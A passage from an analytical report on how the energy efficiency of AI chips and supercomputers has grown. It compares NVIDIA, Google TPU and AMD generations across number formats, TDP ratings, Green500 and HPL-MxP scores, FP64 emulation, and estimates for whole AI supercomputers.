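Counting only floating-point formats overstates how quickly low-precision arithmetic improved. The A100 had no FP8 or FP4, but it could already multiply 8-bit integers at 624 trillion operations per second, or 1.56 trillion per joule. The B300 performs 6.9 times as many FP4 operations per joule, a gain of 1.44x a year.

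The benefit to training also depends on whether a model can learn with so few bits. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) notes that developers often train in higher precision than the lowest the chip supports, to protect accuracy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites several proposals for training in 4 bits. Developers who moved from BF16 on the A100 to FP8 on the B200 gained a factor of 5.8 in operations per watt, compared with 2.9 for those who stayed with BF16.

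### Five generations of TPUs

Desislavov and colleagues left Google's TPUs out of their study because Google offers the chips only as a service and had published too little about them. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It compares five generations of whole pods, Google's name for its TPU supercomputers, and gives their performance per TDP watt relative to the first generation. It does not give the power in watts, so the figures show how quickly Google's pods became more efficient but not whether its chips are more efficient than NVIDIA's.

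| Generation | Year | TPUs in a pod | BF16 peak per TPU (trillion FLOP/s) | Relative performance per TDP watt | The same in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 256 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1,024 | 123 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4,096 | 275 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 8,960 | 459 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 2,307 | 29.3 | 14.7 |

The headline improvement of about 30-fold compares chips using different number formats. Ironwood's relative efficiency of 29.3 is based on its FP8 peak of 4,614 trillion FLOP/s, while the values for the first three generations can only refer to BF16, since those chips had no FP8. Ironwood is half as fast in BF16 as in FP8, so its relative efficiency in BF16 is about 14.7. Over eight years, that lowers the growth in efficiency from 1.5x to 1.4x a year.

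Efficiency also rose unevenly, almost fivefold from 2017 to 2021 but only 6 per cent from TPU v4 to v5p. It then rose 5.6-fold from v5p to Ironwood, or 2.8-fold if the change of number format is excluded. The v5p could already compute in FP8, but no faster than in BF16, so support for a narrower format does not guarantee higher efficiency.

Since TPU v4, a period closer to the one covered by NVIDIA's chips above, BF16 efficiency has grown 1.31x a year, almost the same as the 1.32x from the A100 to the B200. Two companies with different designs thus improved the efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic at similar rates in the early 2020s, though these rates depend a good deal on the start and end points chosen, because each company releases a new design only every two years or so.

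### The 40 per cent trend

Epoch AI's own estimate, roughly 40 per cent a year, is higher than either of these rates. The institute summarised it in a short note dated 23 October 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. The estimate covers leading GPUs and TPUs and is based on their 16-bit performance on tensor cores. Epoch AI published it without a sample size, period, regression method or margin of error, so readers cannot check how much it depends on a few chips. The institute repeated the figure in 2026 in *AI energy use*, a page about the sector's electricity demand.

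The estimate presumably draws on Epoch AI's database of accelerators, which held more than 100 chips when it launched. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, the database includes a GPU or TPU if someone has used it to train a notable model or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. The database excludes CPUs.

A year earlier, in 2023, a better-documented study by Epoch AI found slower growth. It covered 47 accelerators that researchers commonly used in machine learning between 2010 and 2023. For the 43 with the necessary data, it divided FP32 peak performance by TDP and fitted an exponential trend. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, or grew 1.26x a year. When the trend was fitted to each of 1,000 random resamples of the chips, the middle 90 per cent of doubling times lay between 2.7 and 3.3 years. A separate set of general GPUs, drawn from nearly 2,000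 models released between 2006 and 2021, gave a doubling time of 2.7 years. An older study, cited in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, covered more than 4,000 GPUs and found a doubling every three to four years.

Number format explains much of the difference between 26 and 40 per cent. FP32 arithmetic runs on a GPU's ordinary cores, and designers of AI chips have had little reason to improve it. The A100 delivers 49 billion FLOP per joule in FP32, the H100 96 billion and the B200 only 75 billion. (NVIDIA's B200 sheet gives the board's FP32 speed in petaflops, evidently a misprint for teraflops.) The most efficient FP32 chip in the 2023 study was NVIDIA's L40, at 302 billion FLOP per joule, more than three times the H100's figure. With 16-bit tensor cores, however, the H100 is more than twice as efficient as the L40.

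The samples differ as well. A trend through leading chips can rise faster than one through all commonly used chips, particularly if new types of chip enter the leading group. In October 2024, the most efficient accelerator on Epoch AI's measure was MTIA, Meta's in-house chip, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule, against 1.4 trillion for the H100. Both versions of MTIA in Epoch AI's table have less than a fifth of the H100's peak speed, which implies a power rating below 100 watts. The most efficient chip is therefore not necessarily the one a developer would choose for a large training run.

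The estimated growth rate also depends on the period measured. The BF16 efficiency of Google's chips, for example, grew 1.4x a year from 2017 but 1.31x a year from 2021. The record goes back to 2010, but tensor cores are a recent addition, so any trend in 16-bit tensor performance must start around 2017 and depends heavily on the last few generations. In 2023, Epoch AI had such data for only eight accelerators and chose not to fit a trend to them.

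Epoch AI also estimates that the 16-bit speed of machine-learning chips has risen by 36 per cent a year, which does not fit easily with the 40 per cent trend in efficiency. If both rates described the same chips, rated power would have fallen by about 3 per cent a year, but the power of flagship chips has climbed steeply. The two estimates must be based on different sets of chips, or on different ways of choosing the leading ones.

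The efficiency of NVIDIA's flagship chips has grown more slowly than the 40 per cent a year trend when the number format is held fixed. At 1.4x a year, the A100's 0.78 trillion FLOP per joule in May 2020 would have grown to 4.6 trillion by August 2025, more than double the best BF16 figure in the table above. The B200 nearly reaches that level in FP8, at 4.5 trillion, so buyers of these chips could gain 40 per cent a year only by moving from 16 bits to 8. For 16-bit arithmetic since 2020, growth of 1.2x to 1.3x a year fits the specifications better.

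### Where the gains came from

The efficiency gain from NVIDIA's A100 to its H100 came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, rather than from smaller transistors using less power. The A100 has 54 billion transistors made in a 7-nanometre process, according to ALCF (2021), the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in Illinois. The H100 has 80 billion, made in a finer process called 4N. Its dense BF16 speed is 3.2 times the A100's, with 1.5 times the transistors and 1.75 times the power. Each transistor therefore contributes 2.1 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but uses 18 per cent more power, so the chip does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt. The finer process presumably reduced the energy of each switching event, but NVIDIA used up that saving by running the chip harder.

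Wires limit the benefit of smaller transistors. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its capacitance, and Ho and colleagues note that capacitance per unit of length has hardly changed in one or two decades. The total length of wiring on a chip has grown to kilometres. Ho and colleagues estimate that an FP16 operation takes around 0.15 pJ. The H100's rated power works out to 0.71 pJ per operation, so on these numbers arithmetic uses about a fifth of the energy and the rest goes to moving data, control and other overheads.

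Matrix units cut those overheads by using one instruction and one fetched number for many multiplications. On the A100, NVIDIA lists 39 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for the ordinary cores and 312 trillion for the tensor cores. Both run on the same chip with the same TDP, so the tensor cores raise calculated efficiency eightfold. Much of this gain came before 2020, because the A100's predecessor, the V100, already had FP16 tensor cores. Later chips could only widen or refine the units and give them a larger share of the silicon.

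That share can still grow. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of FP16 operations it completes in one clock cycle and got 148,000 transistors per operation. They estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves FP16, the overhead is roughly tenfold. Specialised designs can remove some of it by sharing control circuits among more multipliers, but they can do fewer kinds of work.

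Narrower formats contributed most to best-format growth. The H100 and Ironwood are twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. The B200 is four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, and the B300 is six times as fast. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that 16-bit tensor arithmetic was on average about 8 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, and 8-bit integer arithmetic about 13 times as fast. On the H100, the ratios were 15 and 30. Halving the bit width cannot by itself explain a 15-fold gain, and Epoch AI attributes part of it to NVIDIA having optimised the H100 for narrow formats. The averages exclude chips that gained no speed from lower precision, so they somewhat overstate the gain for accelerators as a whole.

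Using fewer bits per number also reduces the load on memory. A B200's memory delivers 8 trillion bytes a second, so to reach its BF16 peak, the chip has to perform about 560 operations for each number it reads. An FP4 number takes a quarter of the space, so the memory can deliver four times as many per second, matching the fourfold rise in arithmetic speed. Without that saving in space, the faster multipliers would often be idle.

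Memory and packaging affect the calculated efficiency in opposite directions. Faster memory adds to a chip's TDP but not to its peak FLOP/s, so it lowers peak performance per watt even when it helps real programs. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading external memory takes about 5 pJ per bit. At that rate, running the H100's memory at full speed would take 134 watts, a fifth of its TDP, and the B200's would take 320 watts, a third. Newer memory probably needs less energy per bit but is still likely to use a substantial share of the chip's power.

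Designers need some of this bandwidth because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years, while peak speed doubled every 2.3 years. To reach its BF16 peak, a TPU v2 had to perform about 130 operations for each number it read from memory, while Ironwood has to perform about 630. Programs that can't reuse their data enough to do this fall further below the peak with each generation, so their efficiency grows more slowly than the peak efficiency listed on data sheets.

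The H100 is a single die, while the B200 joins two large dies in one package, which allowed NVIDIA to spread the work over more silicon. At the B200's 1,000-watt limit, each die has 500 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, yet is 14 per cent faster than the H100 in BF16. The B200's process, 4NP, is a revision of the H100's 4N, not a new generation, so most of the 59 per cent gain in BF16 efficiency probably came from design and from running each die at lower power.

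Part of the increase in chip speed came from larger power budgets rather than greater efficiency. From the A100 to the B300, BF16 speed rose eightfold while TDP rose 3.5-fold, so efficiency rose 2.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, extra power accounts for 60 per cent of the increase in speed. The split is about the same for Google's pods, whose peak speed rose 3,600-fold as power rose 123-fold and efficiency 29-fold. Most of the extra power came from adding TPUs to each pod, but power per TPU also rose 3.4-fold.

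TPU v5p is the clearest example of a chip that gained speed by using more power. It has the same number and size of matrix units as TPU v4 but is 1.7 times as fast, so Google must have raised the clock speed. Rated power per chip rose about 1.5-fold, and efficiency barely changed.

Peak speed is a poor substitute for efficiency when power ratings are missing. In Epoch AI's table, which omits power ratings, AMD's MI300X of 2023 has 3.4 times the 16-bit tensor speed of the MI250X of 2021. AMD also raised the chip's power limit, so efficiency improved by a smaller factor. The MI325X of 2024 has the same 16-bit peak as the MI300X.

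### What TDP leaves out

TDP is partly a commercial choice. NVIDIA sells the A100 as an SXM module rated at 400 watts and as a plug-in card rated at 250 watts, and it lists the same peak speed for both. Dividing peak speed by TDP makes the card appear 60 per cent more efficient, at 1.25 trillion FLOP per joule in BF16, although it probably cannot sustain that speed on heavy work within 250 watts.

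The H100 NVL, a plug-in version of the H100, has a dense BF16 peak of about 835 trillion FLOP/s and a power limit of 350 to 400 watts. Even at 400 watts, its calculated efficiency is 2.09 trillion FLOP per joule, which is 48 per cent above the SXM version's and only 7 per cent below the B200's. Much of the apparent progress from Hopper to Blackwell therefore disappears when the baseline is a Hopper product with a lower power limit. Growth rates calculated from TDP are more reliable when they compare products of the same type, as the tables above do.

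Comparisons between manufacturers are even less reliable. Epoch AI noted in a 2023 study that companies build different safety margins into their ratings, and that a chip's power draw often exceeds TDP briefly but stays below it on average. It still considers TDP a reasonable approximation for chips that run around the clock in data centres. Software also rarely reaches a chip's peak speed, and Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 70 per cent of peak for machine-learning training.

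The rating also excludes the rest of the server. NVIDIA puts the maximum power of a DGX B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, of which its eight GPUs account for 8 kilowatts. In BF16, the server's efficiency is 1.26 trillion FLOP per joule, compared with 2.25 trillion for the chip alone. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives a similar total, roughly 1.7 kilowatts for each GPU. The whole server is 62 per cent more efficient than the DGX H100, slightly more than the 59 per cent gain between the chips, so the other components did not slow progress between these two generations. They do lower overall efficiency, as does cooling. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips.

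Jouppi and colleagues at Google acknowledge this weakness in their own efficiency figures, which use peak performance and TDP instead of measurements on production work. They cite a recommendation from others at the company to judge accelerators by average power and goodput, the rate at which a system makes useful progress after subtracting time lost to failures.

The same paper contains an indirect check. It reports the carbon emissions from electricity for each operation that three TPU generations usefully perform, and defines them as

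operational emissions per FLOP = emissions per unit of electricity ÷ measured FLOP per unit of electricity

Without credit for purchases of carbon-free energy, emissions were 793 grams per 10¹⁸ FLOP for TPU v4, 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. If Google applied the same emissions factor to all three chips, these figures are inversely proportional to the chips' measured efficiencies. It seems likely that Google did, since the paper states that switching between two ways of accounting for clean energy does not change the ratios between the chips' emissions.

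On this basis, Ironwood is about 3.7 times as efficient as v5p. This is between the 2.8-fold gain calculated from TDP in BF16 and the 5.6-fold gain with Ironwood in FP8. Work that mixes the two formats could explain the result, as could a change in utilisation or in how close the chips run to their power limits. From TPU v4 to Ironwood, efficiency improved 4.1-fold in four years, or 1.42x a year, compared with 1.31x from the BF16 specifications and 1.56x from the mixed-format ones.

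## Why the supercomputer and accelerator figures differ

Number format accounts for most of the gap between accelerator ratings and Green500 scores. Capella, a supercomputer at TU Dresden in Germany, is a useful example because it uses NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. TOP500 lists Capella's efficiency at 68.05 GFLOP/s per watt, the sixth best in June 2026. The H100's 16-bit rating is about 21 times as high.

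### From the chip's rating to Capella's score

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) in FP64 on the tensor cores and, without sparsity, 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, with a TDP of up to 700 watts. The gap then splits as follows:

16-bit rating: 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 1,413 GFLOP/s per watt

FP64 rating: 67 TFLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 95.7 GFLOP/s per watt

format factor: 1,413 ÷ 95.7 = 14.8

remainder: 95.7 ÷ 68.05 = 1.41

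total: 14.8 × 1.41 = 20.8

On a logarithmic scale, the number format accounts for about nine tenths of the gap. The remaining factor of 1.41 arises because HPL runs below peak speed and because the processors, memory and network also draw power.

That remainder is smaller than the ratings would suggest. A DGX H100 server can draw 1.8 times the rated power of its accelerators, and HPL usually reaches 70 to 85 per cent of peak. At 80 per cent of peak and full rated power, the remainder would be 2.3 and the score only 42. Capella's servers probably have less overhead than a DGX, and its chips probably ran below 700 watts, since operators can lower the H100's power limit. Its entry also suggests a separate run tuned for efficiency, because the listed speed of 24.06 PFLOP/s and power of 445 kilowatts give only 54 GFLOP/s per watt. Using that figure would raise the remainder to 1.8 and the total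 gap to 26.

The format factor depends on how designers divide up the chip. AMD's white paper on its MI300 series lists the MI300X at 163.4 TFLOP/s in FP64 on its matrix units and about 2,600 in FP8. FP16 runs at half the FP8 speed, which is eight times the FP64 speed. The MI300A combines CPU cores with six of the same compute dies instead of eight, so it has the same factor of eight, with peaks of about 980 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 123 in FP64.

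El Capitan has 44,544 of these chips, according to the reference page *El Capitan*. Its HPL result works out to 41 TFLOP/s per chip, on 670 watts per chip for the whole machine. If the chips reached their FP16 peak on the same power, the machine would deliver about 1,470 GFLOP/s per watt, 24 times its score of 60.94. The gap is about as large as Capella's, but the format contributes a factor of 8 and the remainder a factor of 3, because HPL reaches only a third of the chip's FP64 matrix peak. (El Capitan's 64 per cent share of peak in the earlier table uses TOP500's peak of about 63 TFLOP/s per chip, apparently the speed of the ordinary cores.)

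### FP64 across chip generations

The two kinds of figures also grow at different rates, because chip makers have expanded low-precision arithmetic while holding back or cutting FP64.

| Chip | Year | FP64 peak (TFLOP/s) | Peak in narrowest floating-point format (TFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | about 20 | 312 (BF16) | 16 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 | 1,979 (FP8) | 30 |
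| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | about 40 | 9,000 (FP4) | 225 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | about 1.4 | 15,000 (FP4) | over 10,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 33 | – | – |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | about 96 | about 380 (FP16) | 4 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 163 | 2,600 (FP8) | 16 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | about 79 | about 10,000 (FP4) | about 130 |
| AMD MI430X | 2027 | 288 (projected) | 9,200 (FP4) | 32 |

*Dense peaks. FP64 is for matrix units where these are faster, except that Rubin and the MI430X have figures only for ordinary (vector) arithmetic.*

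Several FP64 entries are indirect. The A100 entry is inferred from NVIDIA's statement that the H100 tripled FP64 tensor speed to 60 TFLOP/s, an earlier rating for the H100. The B300 entry comes from *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), a paper on FP64 emulation, and the Rubin entry from a comparison by its competitor AMD. The MI355X entry is based on Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists Lux at 317 PFLOP/s in FP64 from just over 4,000 chips.

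NVIDIA's peak FP64 performance per rated watt rose from 49 GFLOP/s on the A100 to 96 on the H100, then fell to about 40 on the B200 and 1 on the B300. From the A100 to the B300, FP64 efficiency fell about fiftyfold while BF16 efficiency rose 2.3-fold. By comparison, Fugaku achieves almost 15 GFLOP/s per watt in FP64 as a complete machine. Rubin restores some FP64 performance, but only to about the 34 TFLOP/s that the H100 reaches without its tensor cores.

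This explains much of the plateau in the Green500. The most powerful newcomer of November 2026, South Korea's Hanggang, still uses the Hopper-based GH200, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The ten most efficient machines kept their June rankings.

Chip makers had a physical and a commercial reason to cut FP64. A multiplier's area grows with the square of its width, so one FP64 multiplier takes the space of many narrower ones. The B300 consists of two dies of the largest printable size, so any FP64 circuits on it displace circuits for AI. Most customers for these chips want AI performance. In a post about the TOP500, NVIDIA said its chips on the list provide over 190 EFLOP/s of AI performance and 4 EFLOP/s of FP64 for scientific calculations "that still require it".

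AMD has instead split its product line. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* describes the MI455X as the chip for AI data centres and the MI430X as the chip for scientific computing. AMD's specifications suggest a trade-off between the two uses: the MI430X has 3.6 times the FP64 speed of the older MI355X, but about 8 per cent less FP4 speed.

### The same machines in mixed precision

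HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision version of HPL, shows how much of the format factor a whole supercomputer can use. The task is still to solve n linear equations, Ax = b, but the computer may do most of the arithmetic in a narrower format. It factors the matrix A in FP32, FP16 or BF16 and uses the factors to find an approximate solution x. It then calculates the residual b − Ax in FP64, uses the same factors to solve for a correction, and adds the correction to x. It repeats these steps, starting from the new residual, until x is as accurate as an FP64 solution. The factorisation takes about n³ operations and each correction only about n², so the corrections add little work. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) describes how Aurora's GPUs do the factorisation in BF16 while its CPUs handle the FP64 steps.

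The speeds below are from TOP500's June 2026 results.

| Machine | Main processor | HPL-MxP speed (EFLOP/s) | Speed-up over HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora | Intel GPU Max | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine | LX2 (CPU only) | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| JUPITER | NVIDIA GH200 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| CHIE-4 | NVIDIA B200 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

TOP500's own table gives a speed-up of 9.6 for El Capitan because it divides by an older HPL score. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) links LineShine's small gain to its lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators. A CPU's vector unit can fit four 16-bit numbers in the space of one 64-bit number, which allows roughly a fourfold gain, whereas matrix units use more of the silicon for low-precision arithmetic.

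CHIE-4 runs HPL-MxP 24.4 times as fast as HPL, both because its chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic and because they are relatively slow at FP64. TOP500's core counts imply that CHIE-4 has about 4,090 B200s and JUPITER about 23,500 GH200s. On those estimates, CHIE-4 is 2.4 times as fast per chip as JUPITER on HPL-MxP but 22 per cent slower on HPL.

TOP500 does not list power for HPL-MxP runs, so we cannot convert the speed-ups into efficiencies. Separate measurements suggest that energy falls by less than running time. McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, read the energy counters in Frontier's servers during HPL and HPL-MxP runs. Mixed precision cut energy use by 79 per cent, which means 4.8 times as many counted operations per joule, assuming the problems were the same size. Multiplying Frontier's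 HPL efficiency of 55 GFLOP/s per watt by 4.8 gives roughly 260 GFLOP/s per watt for HPL-MxP. The paper reports similar trends on Portage, a machine with MI300A chips.

Only programs that consist mostly of dense matrix arithmetic get the full efficiency gain from lower-precision number formats, and other programs gain far less. On HPG-MxP, a benchmark that solves sparse systems and depends more on memory speed, McDaniel and colleagues measured an energy saving of 31 per cent. In *Mixed-Precision For Energy Efficient Computations*, Gedik, Schöne and Iakymchuk (2026) used mixed precision to cut energy use by 30 per cent in a reactor simulator and 25 per cent in LULESH, another simulation code.

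### Emulating FP64 on low-precision units

The corrections in HPL-MxP work for linear equations, but many scientific programs multiply FP64 matrices for other purposes. Software can do this on low-precision units with the Ozaki scheme. Its original form, scheme I, splits each matrix into slices that hold successive groups of digits, as 4,723 splits into 4,700 and 23. It multiplies the slices in pairs without rounding error and adds the results. With d slices per matrix, it needs d(d+1)/2 multiplications, because it skips pairs whose products are too small to matter.

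Scheme II needs fewer multiplications. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2025), in *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines*, carry it out in five steps:

1. Scale each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, and drop the fractions, so that every entry becomes a large integer.
2. Choose N divisors of at most 256, no two of which share a factor. Replace each integer with its remainders on division by them, which turns each matrix into N matrices of 8-bit numbers.
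3. Multiply the N pairs of matrices on the chip's 8-bit integer (INT8) units, which add up the products in 32 bits and so introduce no rounding error.
4. Reconstruct each entry of the full product from its N remainders.
5. Undo the scaling.

The reconstruction uses the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 12 × 17 can be computed with the divisors 5, 7 and 9. The remainders of 12 are 2, 5 and 3, and those of 17 are 2, 3 and 8. Multiplying them pairwise gives 4, 15 and 24, whose remainders are 4, 1 and 6. The only number from 0 to 314 (5 × 7 × 9 − 1) with those remainders is 204, the correct product. More divisors allow larger integers, so the software drops fewer digits in the first step. Uchino and colleagues find that 20 divisors are enough for FP64.

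*Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) compares the two schemes on 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. (DGEMM is the standard name for FP64 matrix multiplication.) Scheme I had an error of 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ with 21 multiplications, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 28 and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 36. For comparison, rounding a number to FP64 causes a relative error of up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. At comparable accuracy, scheme II needed 15 or 16 multiplications where scheme I needed 36 to 45, and was 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast.

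The energy saved by emulating FP64 with INT8 arithmetic depends on how weak the chip's own FP64 units are. On the Intel GPU, a multiply-add takes 100 pJ in FP64 and 1.0 pJ in INT8, so sixteen INT8 multiplications should use about a sixth of the energy of one FP64 multiplication, before any overhead. In the test, efficiency rose 5.3-fold, from 9.5 to 50 GFLOP/s per watt. The board drew more power than with native FP64 but finished in about a tenth of the time.

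Hopper chips have strong FP64 units, so they gain less from emulating FP64 in INT8. The H100 is 30 times as fast in INT8 as in FP64, so 15 INT8 multiplications take half as long as one in FP64. Converting the numbers takes additional time. On the GH200, which has the same kind of GPU, Uchino and colleagues found that emulation was 1.4 times as fast as native FP64 and 43 per cent more power-efficient for sufficiently large matrices.

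Blackwell chips with minimal FP64 hardware have more to gain from emulation. The Blackwell workstation card used in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) reached 1.85 TFLOP/s in native FP64, against nominal speeds of 1,000 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 2,000 trillion in FP4. *Ozaki 2.5* uses a model, not a measured run, to estimate that emulation on the B300 could reach at most about 135 TFLOP/s, nearly 100 times the native speed. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) also emulates the FP64 steps that split the matrices and add up the results, so in principle a chip could multiply FP64 matrices with no FP64 circuits.

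### Whether emulated operations should count

A scientist who needs a matrix product accurate to 16 digits has little reason to care which circuits produced it. On that view, a fair efficiency figure divides the FP64 operations the task would normally require by the energy actually used. HPL-MxP already counts operations this way, using HPL's formula for speed (*HPL-MxP Benchmark*, 2025). If emulation raised KAIROS's whole score by the 43 per cent measured on the GH200, the score would reach about 105 GFLOP/s per watt, and the leading score would have grown 1.14x a year since June 2022 instead of 1.04x. This is an upper estimate, because HPL also includes work other than matrix multiplication.

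The main objection to counting emulated FP64 operations is that the hardware actually performs 8-bit integer operations, about 15 for each FP64 operation counted. The score would therefore depend partly on the emulation algorithm. Switching from scheme I to scheme II would more than double the score on the same chip.

The emulation also differs from FP64 in accuracy. FP64 gives each number its own exponent, while the emulation scales a whole row or column together. Small entries beside very large ones can therefore lose digits unless the software uses more divisors. Uchino and colleagues left a rigorous error analysis to future work.

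Emulation also does little for programs without large matrix multiplications. Uchino and colleagues exclude small matrices and long, narrow ones, where memory speed limits performance. Another TOP500 benchmark, HPCG, is closer to such programs. LineShine reaches 0.022 EFLOP/s on HPCG, 1 per cent of its HPL speed. TOP500 gives no power figures for HPCG, but if each machine drew as much power as on HPL, El Capitan would be only about 10 per cent more efficient than Fugaku on HPCG, whereas it is four times as efficient on HPL. Counting emulated operations in HPL would widen the gap between HPL scores and the performance of such programs. A separate ranking for emulated runs, like the one for HPL-MxP but with metered power, would show the energy saved and keep FP64 scores comparable over time.

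### Chips that keep native FP64

AMD argues that scientific computing still needs FP64 hardware. When it previewed the MI430X in May 2026, AMD (2026) projected more than 200 TFLOP/s of native FP64 and said that AI models trained on simulations inherit the simulations' numerical errors. heise online's *Back to basics* noted that AI played only a minor role in the announcement, unlike in most others. Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale*, a white paper that AMD published, also defends native FP64. AMD has a commercial interest in the argument, but emulation's limits on small matrices and memory-bound programs support part of it.

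By July, AMD had raised its projection to 288 TFLOP/s, 8.7 times Rubin's 33. The comparison covers only FP64 hardware, not emulation. AMD's product page gives no power rating, so the chip's efficiency is unknown. It would exceed the H100's rated 96 GFLOP/s per watt if it drew less than 3,000 watts, and would be twice as efficient as the H100 at 1,500 watts. AMD expects the chip to be available in 2027. Oak Ridge plans to use it in Discovery, due in 2028, and two planned European machines, Alice Recoque and Herder, will also use it.

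## Estimates for whole AI supercomputers

Owners of the largest AI machines rarely publish metered power or enter the TOP500, so researchers have to estimate efficiency from chip counts and ratings. In the most extensive attempt, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the 16-bit efficiency of leading AI supercomputers, with cooling included, rose 34% a year between 2019 and early 2025, while the power these machines needed doubled every year.

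### The data set

Pilz and colleagues count a machine as an AI supercomputer if it uses AI chips, is on one campus and, when it entered service, had at least 1 per cent of the leading machine's performance. They found about 500 such machines from 2019 to early 2025 in company announcements, the TOP500 list, automated web searches and a database of notable AI models. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, and staff checked the most important entries by hand.

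After removing planned, doubtful and duplicate entries, the team had 389 machines that entered service in 2019 or later. The growth rates come from trends fitted to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they started up. Unlike the Green500, this sample is selected for speed rather than efficiency.

The data set covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and coverage varies by chip type and company. It includes between 20 and 37 per cent of the H100s made by the end of 2024 but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs. It includes about 43 per cent of Meta's chips and none of Apple's. The missing TPU pods are probably the most serious gap for the efficiency trend, since some of them may have belonged in the top ten.

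### From chip counts to watts

Owners reported a power figure for only 15 per cent of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues used a formula:

peak power = TDP per chip × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

The estimates use a system overhead of 2.03 for every machine, which covers CPUs, network switches and storage. They also use a PUE that falls from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. This is the average PUE for all American data centres minus 0.29, because the PUE of specialised AI facilities was lower by that amount in 2023.

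Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest machine in the data set. In March 2025 it had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Both chips have a TDP of 700 watts and the same 16-bit peak, so the calculation is

power: 700 W × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 MW

peak speed: 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 200,000 ≈ 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

efficiency: 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ 313 × 10⁶ W ≈ 0.63 trillion FLOP per joule

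This is 45 per cent of the 1.41 trillion that the H100 achieves on its own.

The overhead of 2.03 looks too high. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the later documentation for the same data, uses 1.82, the maximum power of a DGX H100 server divided by that of its eight accelerators. With this value, Colossus needs 280 megawatts and its efficiency rises to 0.71 trillion FLOP per joule. The growth rate hardly changes, because the same multiplier applies to every estimated machine.

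The reported power figures are also inconsistent, because some owners include cooling and others do not. The TOP500 lists average power during a benchmark, so Pilz and colleagues multiply it by 1.5 to approximate peak power and then by PUE. This would raise El Capitan's 29.7 megawatts on HPL to about 50 megawatts.

As a check, the team compared reported and calculated power for machines that had both, and found a correlation of 0.97. This is a weak test of accuracy because the machines range from under a megawatt to hundreds of megawatts, and over that range the correlation would be high even if many estimates were wrong by a third. It also would not reveal an error that affected all the estimates equally.

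### Growth from 2019 to 2025

| Quantity | Growth factor | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak performance | 2.5x a year | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6x a year | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x a year | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0x a year | 1.6–2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34x a year | 1.25–1.43 |

These rates are reasonably consistent, although Pilz and colleagues fitted each one separately. Multiplying the growth rates for chip count and performance per chip gives 2.56x a year, close to the 2.5x for total performance. Dividing 2.5 by the efficiency growth of 1.34 gives power growth of 1.87x a year, slightly below the fitted 2.0x but well within its interval. Dividing 2.5 by the fitted power growth of 2.0 gives efficiency growth of 1.25x a year, at the bottom of its range.

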